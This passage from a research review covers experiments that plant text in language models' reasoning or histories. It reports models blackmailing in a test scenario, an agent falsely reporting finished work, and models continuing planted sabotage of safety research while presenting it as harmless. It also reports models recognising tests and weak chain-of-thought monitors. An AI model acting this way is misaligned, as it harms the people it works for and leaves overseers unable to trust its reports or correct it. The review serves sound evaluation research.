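|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

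In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence and kept to its plan.

In the blackmail scenario, sentences from all four sources changed the model's immediate plan about equally often. But handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled ones lowered them much more, sometimes to zero. The next line or two of reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will finally do.

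Macar and colleagues think that foreign sentences trigger error correction, which leads the model to ignore or soon override them. In one run, the handwritten line "Actually, I'm not sure about this" had no effect, and the model went on working out who held the keycard. In another, the model had been speculating that Kyle's lover had his passcode. After the resampled line "However, that's speculative", it dropped the idea and considered writing to the board about the business risks of the wipe.

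These examples also suggest a simpler explanation, that resampled sentences may work better because they are relevant to the previous thought. "That's speculative" responds to the claim just before it, whereas a stock expression of doubt could go anywhere. The model has only the text to go on, so any advantage of resampled sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit. High probability alone doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers also had an AI agent compose sentences while it could see the probabilities the model assigned to them, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. They conclude that a sentence has to match the model's distribution in some fuller sense, but relevance to the previous thought would explain much of the same evidence.

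The local pattern was different in mathematics, where resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a handwritten sentence fits in more easily.

### When random insertions work better

In 2026 another group of researchers compared ways of steering models by editing their reasoning, and found that off-policy edits worked better than on-policy ones. They tested five situations, including a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek R1. The simplest method inserted prewritten steering text at random places. Another replaced certain words with the prewritten text when they appeared. The on-policy method was also triggered by certain words, such as "leverage" in the blackmail scenario, but it had the model regenerate the passage, up to ten times, until the word was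 gone. Random insertion worked best in most situations. The on-policy method achieved little in any of them, even when the researchers allowed more interventions.

The two studies use the word "resampling" for different procedures. Macar and colleagues generate many candidates and keep one that expresses an intended meaning, such as doubt, which gives the model something new to respond to. The steering study rejects a passage if it contains a certain word and accepts whatever the model writes instead, so the model can return to the same idea in other words. For example, a model about to write that the affair gives it leverage can instead write that Kyle would do a lot to keep it quiet, and continue with the same plan. The resilience results are consistent with this, since thoughts about leverage and plans were among the harder ones to remove.

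The number of edits differed as well. Random insertion added the steering text about once in every tenth of the reasoning, up to a set limit, and most runs reached that limit. The methods that waited for a word could act only when it appeared, so they often made fewer edits under the same limit. Macar and colleagues were measuring the effect of single sentences. One remark in a long piece of reasoning can easily fail to change what the model does, but repeating it may succeed. The aims also differ, because steering a model only requires its behaviour to change, while explaining why it acts requires an edit that resembles reasoning the model might have produced itself.

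A fair comparison would insert the same number of sentences, with the same meaning and at the same places, and vary only their source. Macar and colleagues come close to this for single sentences, and their result is the better evidence about how a model treats its own reasoning. Their result doesn't show that off-policy text generally has a weak effect.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a clear counterexample in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions where one item almost always appeared. Einstein, for instance, was in over 99% of the normal answers about scientists. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out. The item's appearance rate fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on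 the model and the wording.

Some of these thoughts gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, while others gave an absurd one, hatred of humans. DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 44% of answers after the plausible reasons and 26% after the absurd ones. The absurd reasons therefore worked better, but they should have worked less well if distance from the model's own writing were the main obstacle. However, they were also more emphatic, with phrases in capitals.

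The effect of planted text seems to depend heavily on how directly it dictates the outcome. "NO Einstein" rules Einstein out, and a model has little reason to go against that when the question is a matter of opinion, whereas "But I'm not sure" leaves every option open. Handwritten thoughts can therefore mislead an evaluator in both directions. A vague thought may have no effect even though the model would have acted on a similar thought of its own, while a blunt order may mainly show that the model follows orders it finds in its reasoning.

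### Moving whole passages to another prompt

Researchers can also leave the model's reasoning unchanged and edit the question above it. Macar and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model, on multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. Some versions of the questions included a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers selected 40 problems on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each, they found a piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor.

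They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually. If the hint had worked through one decisive false step, the share would have jumped when that step appeared. The high rates over the last few sentences are unsurprising because the reasoning had more or less stated its conclusion by then, so the evidence of how the hint worked is in the earlier rise.

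Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, towards the hinted answer. These models often start to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The experiment also separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the hint, because the transplanted reasoning still has an effect when the hint is no longer in the context. A planted passage can therefore carry a bias even if no single sentence in it looks wrong.

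An independent repeat of the experiment, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the 14B model's reasoning to two smaller models. It also found that some questions in the original data were duplicates, and it removed them. These are the shares of hinted answers without any transplanted reasoning and with all of it:

| Model that continues | No reasoning | Full reasoning |
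|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, which wrote it | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31% | 77% |

The first row covers 28 problems and the others 36. This reasoning was off-policy for the two smaller models, but it still changed their answers substantially. A model can easily override a sentence of doubt written by another model, but it has little left to do except agree when it is given a complete argument that leads up to the conclusion. The small DeepSeek model may also have been easier to sway because it comes from the same line of training as the model that wrote the reasoning.

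As a control, the repeat also gave the same small models reasoning that led to the correct answer, and they followed it about as readily as the hinted reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B resisted the planted reasoning on some problems, and this depended more on which answer it already favoured than on whether the reasoning was bad. On seven of 35 problems it mostly rejected the hinted reasoning, and without any planted text it had chosen the hinted answer on those problems only 1% of the time. On six others it resisted the correct reasoning, and it had rarely favoured the correct answer on those without planted text.

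An agent that abandons planted reasoning that leads to sabotage may do so only because it strongly preferred a different next step. To rule this out, an evaluator can plant harmless reasoning that leads to an equally unlikely step and see whether the agent abandons that too. Separately, an agent may abandon planted reasoning because it recognises that the words are not its own.

### Reasoning from a misaligned model

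In the transplant experiment a hint caused the bias, but training can also cause bias. Researchers call a model emergently misaligned if narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, has made it misbehave across many other subjects. If such a model gives a harmful answer on one attempt and a decent one on the next, its reasoning might already differ before it answers.

The 2026 post *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers* describes an experiment on Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice. The author chose 300 questions on which the model had given both aligned and misaligned answers. For each question, the model received one of its own earlier reasoning traces and continued from it four times. The trace came from either the same question or a different one, and it had led to either an aligned or a misaligned answer.

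| Planted reasoning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Same question, had led to an aligned answer | 54.3% |
| Same question, had led to a misaligned answer | 65.2% |
| Different question, had led to an aligned answer | 70.1% |
| Different question, had led to a misaligned answer | 69.9% |

On the same question, reasoning that had once led to a misaligned answer produced misaligned answers about 11 percentage points more often than reasoning that had led to an aligned one. (The post's text gives the gap as 7.9%, which doesn't match its results.) So the reasoning accounts for some of the misconduct, but not for most of the variation, because even reasoning that had led to an aligned answer produced a misaligned one more than half the time. Whether the model gives a harmful answer or a decent one is often settled only after its reasoning ends.

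Any sign in the reasoning that the answer will be misaligned is hard to detect. In a companion post, *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor*, the same author trained software to predict from the reasoning alone whether the answer would be misaligned. On the author's scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. A program that counts words and phrases scored 0.591 and a small language model scored 0.599, but predicting only from which topics tend to go wrong scored 0.569. A stronger model that followed the argument might do better, since a harmful answer could depend on one false claim, such as a claim about a point of law, made in ordinary words.

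The replay itself may also have changed the model's behaviour. If the planted passages were faithful copies, the two same-question rates, weighted by how often each kind of reasoning occurs, should average to the 55% rate with nothing planted. They average about 60%. The gap could instead come from how the author selected questions or from the exclusion of answers that ran too long.

The reasoning from other questions distorted the result much more. It raised the share of misaligned answers to 70% whether it had originally led to a good answer or a bad one, so misaligned content can't be the cause. Perhaps reasoning about the wrong question doesn't help the model, which then falls back on its bad training, or perhaps the grader marks confused answers as misaligned. An evaluator who planted only the misaligned reasoning from other questions would have seen the share of misaligned answers rise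 by 15 points and could easily have blamed the misaligned content.

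## Tests of recovery from planted mistakes

Planted mistakes in mathematics, code and office tasks are easier to score than planted misconduct, because people agree on whether a sum is right but can disagree about whether an answer is misaligned. Models also make enough mistakes of their own for researchers to compare with the planted ones.

Interpreting a recovery rate requires two comparisons. Suppose an evaluator plants the claim that 1% of 1,200 requests is 120 in the coding agent's reasoning, and the agent still finishes its job correctly in 70% of rollouts. If it also succeeds in 70% of rollouts with nothing planted, the error did no harm. If it normally succeeds in 95%, the error did harm, but perhaps the agent can't spot this kind of error at all. To find out, the evaluator can put the same claim in a user's message. If the agent corrects the user but not itself, it has the necessary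 knowledge but fails to use it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) scores recovery by comparing the state in which an agent leaves its environment after a fault with the state that the same model reaches on the same task without one. A model that can't do the task anyway therefore doesn't count as failing to recover. Two fault-free runs can end differently by chance, so the researchers score those against each other to see how much disagreement to expect.

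### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, covering nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers kept only problems that all the models had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, disturbed it in one of seven ways, and had the model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

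| Type | Planted text | Median change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A correct next step by another model | +6% |
| Benign | A paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% |
| Neutral | Random characters scattered through the last step | +18% |
| Neutral | A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Adversarial | A wrong next step | +16% |
| Adversarial | An invented mathematical fact | +20% |
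| Adversarial | The opening of a chain of thought on another subject | +35% |

The models nearly always recovered. When the researchers planted a wrong step 30% of the way through the logic problems, eight of the nine models still gave the right answer at least 94% of the time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. The researchers then planted five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning. The two strongest models stayed at 99%, while the smallest fell to 46%. Early disturbances did more damage than late ones, perhaps because a model that is 90% of the way through has usually written down most of the solution.

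The smallest model's score probably overstates the effect of the planted step. A model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it every time, so some of the failures would have happened without the planted step.

Recovery also depended more on which model continued the text than on which had written it. When von Recum and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B continue disturbed reasoning from the smallest model, QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems. The smallest model was robust on 67% when it continued reasoning from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65% when it continued its own.

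Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, although it was meant to be harmless. The researchers think this is because models recover by expressing doubt, in phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of the sentences in their reasoning normally express doubt. That share jumped after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences, but it was only 8% after a paraphrase. The paraphrase had removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the same confident style.

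This result calls for caution because the paraphrase replaced everything before the cut, whereas the other interventions changed a single step. A few paraphrases may also have lost something the solution needed, since another model judged 92% to 98% of a sample equivalent to the original, depending on the subject. Still, evaluators often plant tidy, confident text, and a model may be less likely to question it for that reason alone.

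Final accuracy doesn't show how much extra reasoning recovery takes. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the typical model's reasoning, while inserting a wrong step added only about a sixth. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even after a *correct* step from another model, so its extra length is a reaction to being interrupted and not to errors. The table gives medians because this one model raises the study's averages.

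Adding the word "Wait" right after the planted text helped most when that text had changed the subject. At the 10% mark, it raised robustness on the logic problems by 21 percentage points. After a wrong step or an invented fact, it added only about one point, but robustness had little room to improve in those cases.

### When one changed digit is enough

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results of its calculations. In one case, they changed the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. They pasted the altered reasoning into the question with the words "Below is your previous thought" and asked several reasoning models to solve the problem, which all of them could do unaided.

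On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time. OpenAI's o1 adopted it about a third of the time (a score of 0.67 on the study's scale, which runs from 0.5 for no influence to 1 for complete adoption), and o3-mini never did. Telling the models that the reasoning contained errors made no difference to Kimi k1.5 or Doubao. After the same warning, o3-mini adopted the digit half the time, but with only six word problems, that is a change of about three answers.

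The most important difference between the two experiments is probably how hard the error is to detect. The altered product is off by about six parts in a billion, too little for a rough estimate to reveal, and because the error comes at the end, no later step conflicts with it. A model has to redo the multiplication to notice the error. The invented fact that von Recum and colleagues give as an example concerns multiplying any two-digit number by 9, and it contradicts the problem's wording. Cui and colleagues also found that models resisted errors better when more digits had changed.

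The planted text was also in a different place. In the larger study a model resumed its own unfinished reasoning, while here it started afresh after being given a finished solution, which for every model except DeepSeek-R1 was another model's work. A model told that it has already solved the problem has some reason to trust the result.

### The same error from the user and from the model

Being in the user's message doesn't by itself make an error harder to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. For instance, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. If P(own) is the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer after an error in its own text, and P(user) is the share after the same error in the user's text, then

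blind spot = 1 − P(own) / P(user)

This is 0 if the model does equally well in both cases and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own text. Across 14 models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. These are the average shares of right answers:

| Planted error | In the user's message | In the model's answer | In the model's answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91% | 50% | 96% |
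| Wrong step in a school word problem | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Error from a model's solution to a harder problem | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many errors that they left uncorrected. Tsui attributes this to training data. In common training datasets for non-reasoning models, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however", while reasoning datasets contain dozens per example. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections raised its success rate after errors in its own answer from 14% to 62% on the trivial questions and from 2% to 36% on the word problems.

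However, the comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its speaker. A user's message calls for a new reply, but after a complete answer from the model, such as "The answer is 3.", the most likely next token is the one that ends the turn. Part of the blind spot may be this tendency to stop after a finished answer. That would also explain why "Wait" works so well, since it makes stopping there unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of speaker and position. An evaluator could separate them better by putting the error in one of the model's completed earlier turns and having the user ask it to continue.

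### Varying the share of errors

Most of the experiments so far plant one error, but agents on long jobs build up many, and each might make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers, set the share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

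Like a drug trial with several doses, the test compares histories with different shares of errors, including none. The history with no errors shows how much accuracy falls because the conversation is long. Any further fall as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, and a steady fall is hard to attribute to an oddity in one planted sentence.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history increased. Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more mistakes after a history full of them.

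Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks and not just to continue text. They may also have avoided the effect because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context and they rarely referred back to their old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect on its own.

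The experiment measures whether old errors lead to new ones, not whether a model finds and repairs the old ones. Its design would still suit studies of misconduct, because an agent might react differently to a history with one improper edit than to one with thirty, and a test that uses only one number of improper edits can't show this.

### Inheriting a failed attempt

An agent's mistakes can also remain outside its context, in files, databases and installed software, and these traces may be all that the next agent finds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 states in which an earlier agent had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave five newer agents the original request and the altered code repository (for DeepSWE tasks) or whole machine (for Terminal-Bench tasks), without any history or hint that the attempt had failed. The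 same agents also did the tasks from a clean start.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

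Every agent did much worse with the inherited work than from a clean start, even though the typical DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the tests. On DeepSWE, an agent's clean-start score did not predict how well it took over failed work. The correlation between the two rankings was about −0.1, where −1 would be a full reversal. Li and colleagues describe the rankings as reversed, which fits Qwen-3.8-Flash's rise from last place to second but not Kimi-K2.8-Preview's drop from fourth to last. On Terminal-Bench the order stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.8, though this part covers only 21 tasks.

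The agents always inspected the inherited changes but treated them as nearly finished. No agent discarded the work and started again, although on DeepSWE this was always possible. In 59% to 88% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the agents passed most of those tests from a clean start. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted without editing a file. It reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to fix it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, while three of the other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30.

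An earlier benchmark, *Recovery-Bench* (2025), also found that performance in recovery can differ from performance from a clean start. It starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed runs. GPT-5 did relatively poorly from a clean start but much better in recovery. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) criticises one of the benchmark's measures for not distinguishing shared success from shared failure.

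Some damage can't be undone, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for failing to undo it. An evaluator can check whether the inherited state is repairable by applying a known correct repair and running the tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports such a check at successive points in failed runs. The share of states that could still be repaired differed between benchmarks and between two parts of the same benchmark.

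#### What the history reveals about the damage

Li and colleagues left out the earlier agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues kept the history and varied its contents in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They took 319 states in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up with the right value.

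A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, from 51% with an empty note of the same length. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%, although the agent could have copied the correct value from the history. One likely reason is that the false record marked the square as done. Most runs used up their limit of 24 steps, so some of the difference could come from agents that were cut off before they finished.

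An evaluator who corrects the history but not the environment creates a third situation, which may be harder than the original but can also arise naturally. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs where an agent had declared its work finished, the grid held a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Developers can also plant bad reasoning during training, so that models learn to abandon it. In the Meta study *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues first measured how easily such reasoning misleads a model. They had models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by a different, small model with weak safeguards. On 313 harmful requests, the share of safe answers from one Qwen model fell from 95% to 77%.

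The training method RECAP plants unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and overcautious reasoning after innocent ones. The model then writes several continuations of each planted passage. Each continuation is rewarded only for its final answer, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To earn a high reward, the model usually has to turn away from the planted reasoning. The update excludes the planted words, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

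The next table gives the share of safe answers for two DeepSeek reasoning models. The comparison method is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests.

| Training | Llama-8B, ordinary start | Llama-8B, unsafe reasoning planted | Qwen-14B, ordinary start | Qwen-14B, unsafe reasoning planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of either kind | 57.8% | 45.1% | 68.7% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
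| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The method worked best when about half the training requests included planted reasoning. When every harmful request included it, the models failed to learn how to start safely on their own. Planting *safe* reasoning gave worse results than planting nothing, since a model could earn the reward just by following it.

After such training, a high recovery score is weaker evidence about anything else. The two trained versions of Qwen-14B are equally safe from an ordinary start, at 99.0%, but differ by almost 18 points when unsafe reasoning is planted, because the RECAP version was trained on that situation. An evaluator who used the planted test to measure how carefully a model checks its own thinking would rate the RECAP version far higher, but it may only have learned to recognise the start of a harmful plan and turn back. That skill might not help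 it catch a wrong lemma or a forgotten file, because neither looks like the start of a harmful plan.

The training carried over to some situations it hadn't covered. It improved safety on requests that were disguised to get past a model's safeguards and came with no planted reasoning. It also still worked when the planted text came from models that had supplied none of the training examples. But all of these tests concern how to answer a harmful request. Peng and colleagues planted nothing in mathematics problems during training. They report that the models' ordinary mathematics scores held steady, but leave to future work whether the models became better at recovering from flawed mathematics.

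Tsui's results give some reason to expect recovery training to help with kinds of error it doesn't focus on. More than 98% of the correction examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B came from outside mathematics, yet the model became much better at correcting planted mathematical errors. Researchers still need to measure how far recovery training generalises for each kind of error, using examples left out of the training. Outside evaluators rarely know which examples a company left out, so a model that corrects inherited sabotage may have been trained on very similar transcripts.

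### Planted errors and natural ones

A model's own mistakes usually seem plausible to it when it makes them. An evaluator who plants an error by changing a digit or asking another model for a false statement doesn't check whether the error seems plausible to the model being tested, so that model may find it much easier to detect.

In Tsui's data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of school word problems and 58% of harder ones when planted errors appeared in a user's message. When the message contained errors that the model had itself made on other mathematics problems, it reached the right answer only 6% of the time. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised this to 13%. Llama-3.1-8B solved 65%, 18% and 10% on the same three tests. Some of the gap reflects harder problems, but that difficulty is relevant because models make most of their mistakes on problems that are hard for them, which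 von Recum and colleagues excluded by design.

Natural errors also differ in kind from planted ones. In the work that Li and colleagues collected, the earlier agent had often left something out, such as a needed change to a file. Later agents changed these neglected files in only 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 40% to 48% from a clean start. A model can doubt a planted false sentence when it reads it, but to find an omission it has to compare the work with the original request.

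Planting errors at fixed fractions of the reasoning puts them in easy and difficult passages alike, while a model's own errors probably cluster in the difficult ones. If most natural errors occur early, averaging over five evenly spaced points will overstate recovery, because late errors do less damage.

These differences suggest that recovery rates from planted errors usually overestimate how often models repair their own mistakes. The altered digits and the paraphrases are exceptions, because they made recovery harder in ways that ordinary errors may not. Comparisons within one experiment, such as early against late errors or a user's text against the model's own, are more reliable, although their results could also change with a different kind of error.

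Models make mistakes often enough that an evaluator can resume a model's own failed runs instead of planting mistakes. But someone then has to find the first mistake in each run, which is slow when the transcript is long. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't correct its own error may have overlooked something it knows or may lack the knowledge to correct it. Planted errors help separate these explanations if the evaluator first checks that the model can correct the same error in someone else's work.

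## Agents given a history of misconduct

Agents that take over faulty code from another agent often leave the faults in place, and they may also continue sabotage that is already under way. The UK AI Security Institute's continuation test measures how often a model continues an attempt to undermine safety research when its own history already contains that attempt.

The institute built this test on an unprompted one, in which the evaluators plant nothing. UK AISI's suite has 297 scenarios, each a whole research task that the model has to finish without human help. The scenarios differ in the research's purpose, its method, and whether it would threaten the tested model's continued operation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes an earlier version, in which the graders had notes for each scenario on what good and poor work would look like and how a model might sabotage it. Graders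 need such notes because bad research is common and usually innocent. For example, an agent that trains a monitor on too little data may be hostile or just careless.

The continuation test begins these scenarios with a sabotage trajectory that another model wrote and the evaluators cut short. An iterative process makes the trajectory more realistic before the tested model continues from the cut. The tested model works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, which the institute connected to Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. The headline rate counts only active continuation, so a model that continues the sabotage in 7% of cases hasn't necessarily corrected anything in the other 93%.

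### Results for four Claude models

| Model | Sabotage with nothing planted | Active continuation of planted sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an earlier checkpoint (a version saved at a particular stage of training) continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. That difference is larger than the gap between the later checkpoint and either of the 4.6 models, so a rate measured on one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Anthropic wrote that it was disappointed by the result but believed it to be "a fairly narrow weakness", since the model had improved in other respects, including its resistance to planted text that invites ordinary misuse.

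A zero in the unprompted column is weaker evidence if the model often refused tasks, because a model that declines the work has no chance to sabotage it. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety research in the institute's earlier round. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so their zeros are more informative. But all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. Any sabotage that the graders missed is most likely to be among those unfinished tasks, because a saboteur would have good reason to look incompetent.

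The strength of the evidence from Opus 4.7's zero in the continuation test depends partly on the number of rollouts. The institute found a certain kind of concealment in 5% of Opus 4.6's continuations. If that is a simple share, there must have been at least 19 continuations for it to round to 5%. Opus 4.6 continued in 3% of rollouts, so it had more than 500 rollouts in total. If Opus 4.7 had as many and they were independent, its true rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Rollouts that share a scenario aren't fully independent, so the real bound is looser.

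Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026, may be worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5 is about seven times likelier than older versions to compromise safety research, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. This probably refers to the continuation test, because the older models scored zero on the unprompted one, so a sevenfold increase could not be calculated from it. If so, the rate would be about 20% with Opus 4.6 as the comparison and nearly 50% with Mythos Preview. Another repeat of the test may be delayed, because Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites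 the *Financial Times*.

### Reasoning about sabotage without reporting it

Some models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work to the user as harmless. The institute found this mismatch in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5% for Opus 4.6.

These percentages cover only cases where the planted history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model then actively continued it. If every planted history had contained such reasoning, the mismatch would have appeared in about 4.6% of all Mythos Preview's rollouts (65% of 7%), compared with 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. The 4.6% estimate is uncertain because the 65% may belong to the checkpoint that continued in 12% of cases. Anthropic notes that the results come from an early version of Mythos Preview unless it states otherwise.

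UK AISI doesn't know why the models differ, but the way mismatches are measured may explain part of the difference. A model can only conceal a thought about sabotage if it has one, so a model that continues without realising that its history contains sabotage will never show a mismatch. In most of its continuations, Mythos Preview therefore knew about the sabotage, at least in the sense that its reasoning discussed it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 may more often have continued without noticing the sabotage, or they may have been more open about it.

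The planted reasoning may also have caused the secrecy. An agent in a sabotage trajectory usually plans to hide its work, and a model that continues with that plan would hide it too. But all the models faced histories of this kind, so the planted text alone can't explain why one of them concealed so much more than the others.

### Whether the models recognise the test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. The institute measured evaluation awareness in two ways. It asked models to tell real deployment transcripts from reproductions of the same tasks made with its test software, and it counted how often they brought up the possibility of a test on their own. Anthropic's card gives the results for three of the models:

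| Model | Accuracy when asked: unprompted test | Accuracy when asked: continuation test | Mentions a test on its own: unprompted test | Mentions a test on its own: continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 78% | 74% | 12% | 2.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 68% | 16% | 3.9% |

The real and reproduced tasks were the same, so the models must have picked up traces of the software or of how it generates transcripts. The sabotage scenarios may be easier to recognise than these reproductions, because real work seldom offers such convenient opportunities.

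Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 mentioned being tested far less often when they continued a planted history, although they were about as good at recognising a test when asked. The planted reasoning presumably contains no mention of a test, and the experiments with paraphrased reasoning suggested that models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. In a continuation test, the lack of any mention of testing is therefore especially weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test.

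Evaluation awareness matters most for Opus 4.7, because UK AISI found it notably elevated in the preview version of that model without asking about it. The model's perfect score could therefore partly reflect suspicion that it was being tested. Comparing rollouts in which it voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't can't settle the question, because it didn't continue the misconduct in either group and may have had suspicions that it never wrote down. The institute found little sign that any of the four models recognised the planted text as not their own.

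### An earlier test with a single step

The institute's test grew out of a simpler one described by Wang and colleagues. The simpler test uses 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents steal model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked real, and the software revised them until they passed. The process also marked the messages that contained evidence of misconduct. The evaluators then picked one marked message at random from the last quarter of each transcript, cut the transcript just before that message, and had the tested model write a single reply.

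Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the replies, answering yes or no to whether the new reply continued the misconduct and whether it explicitly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Its instructions were not to blame the model for anything in the planted part.

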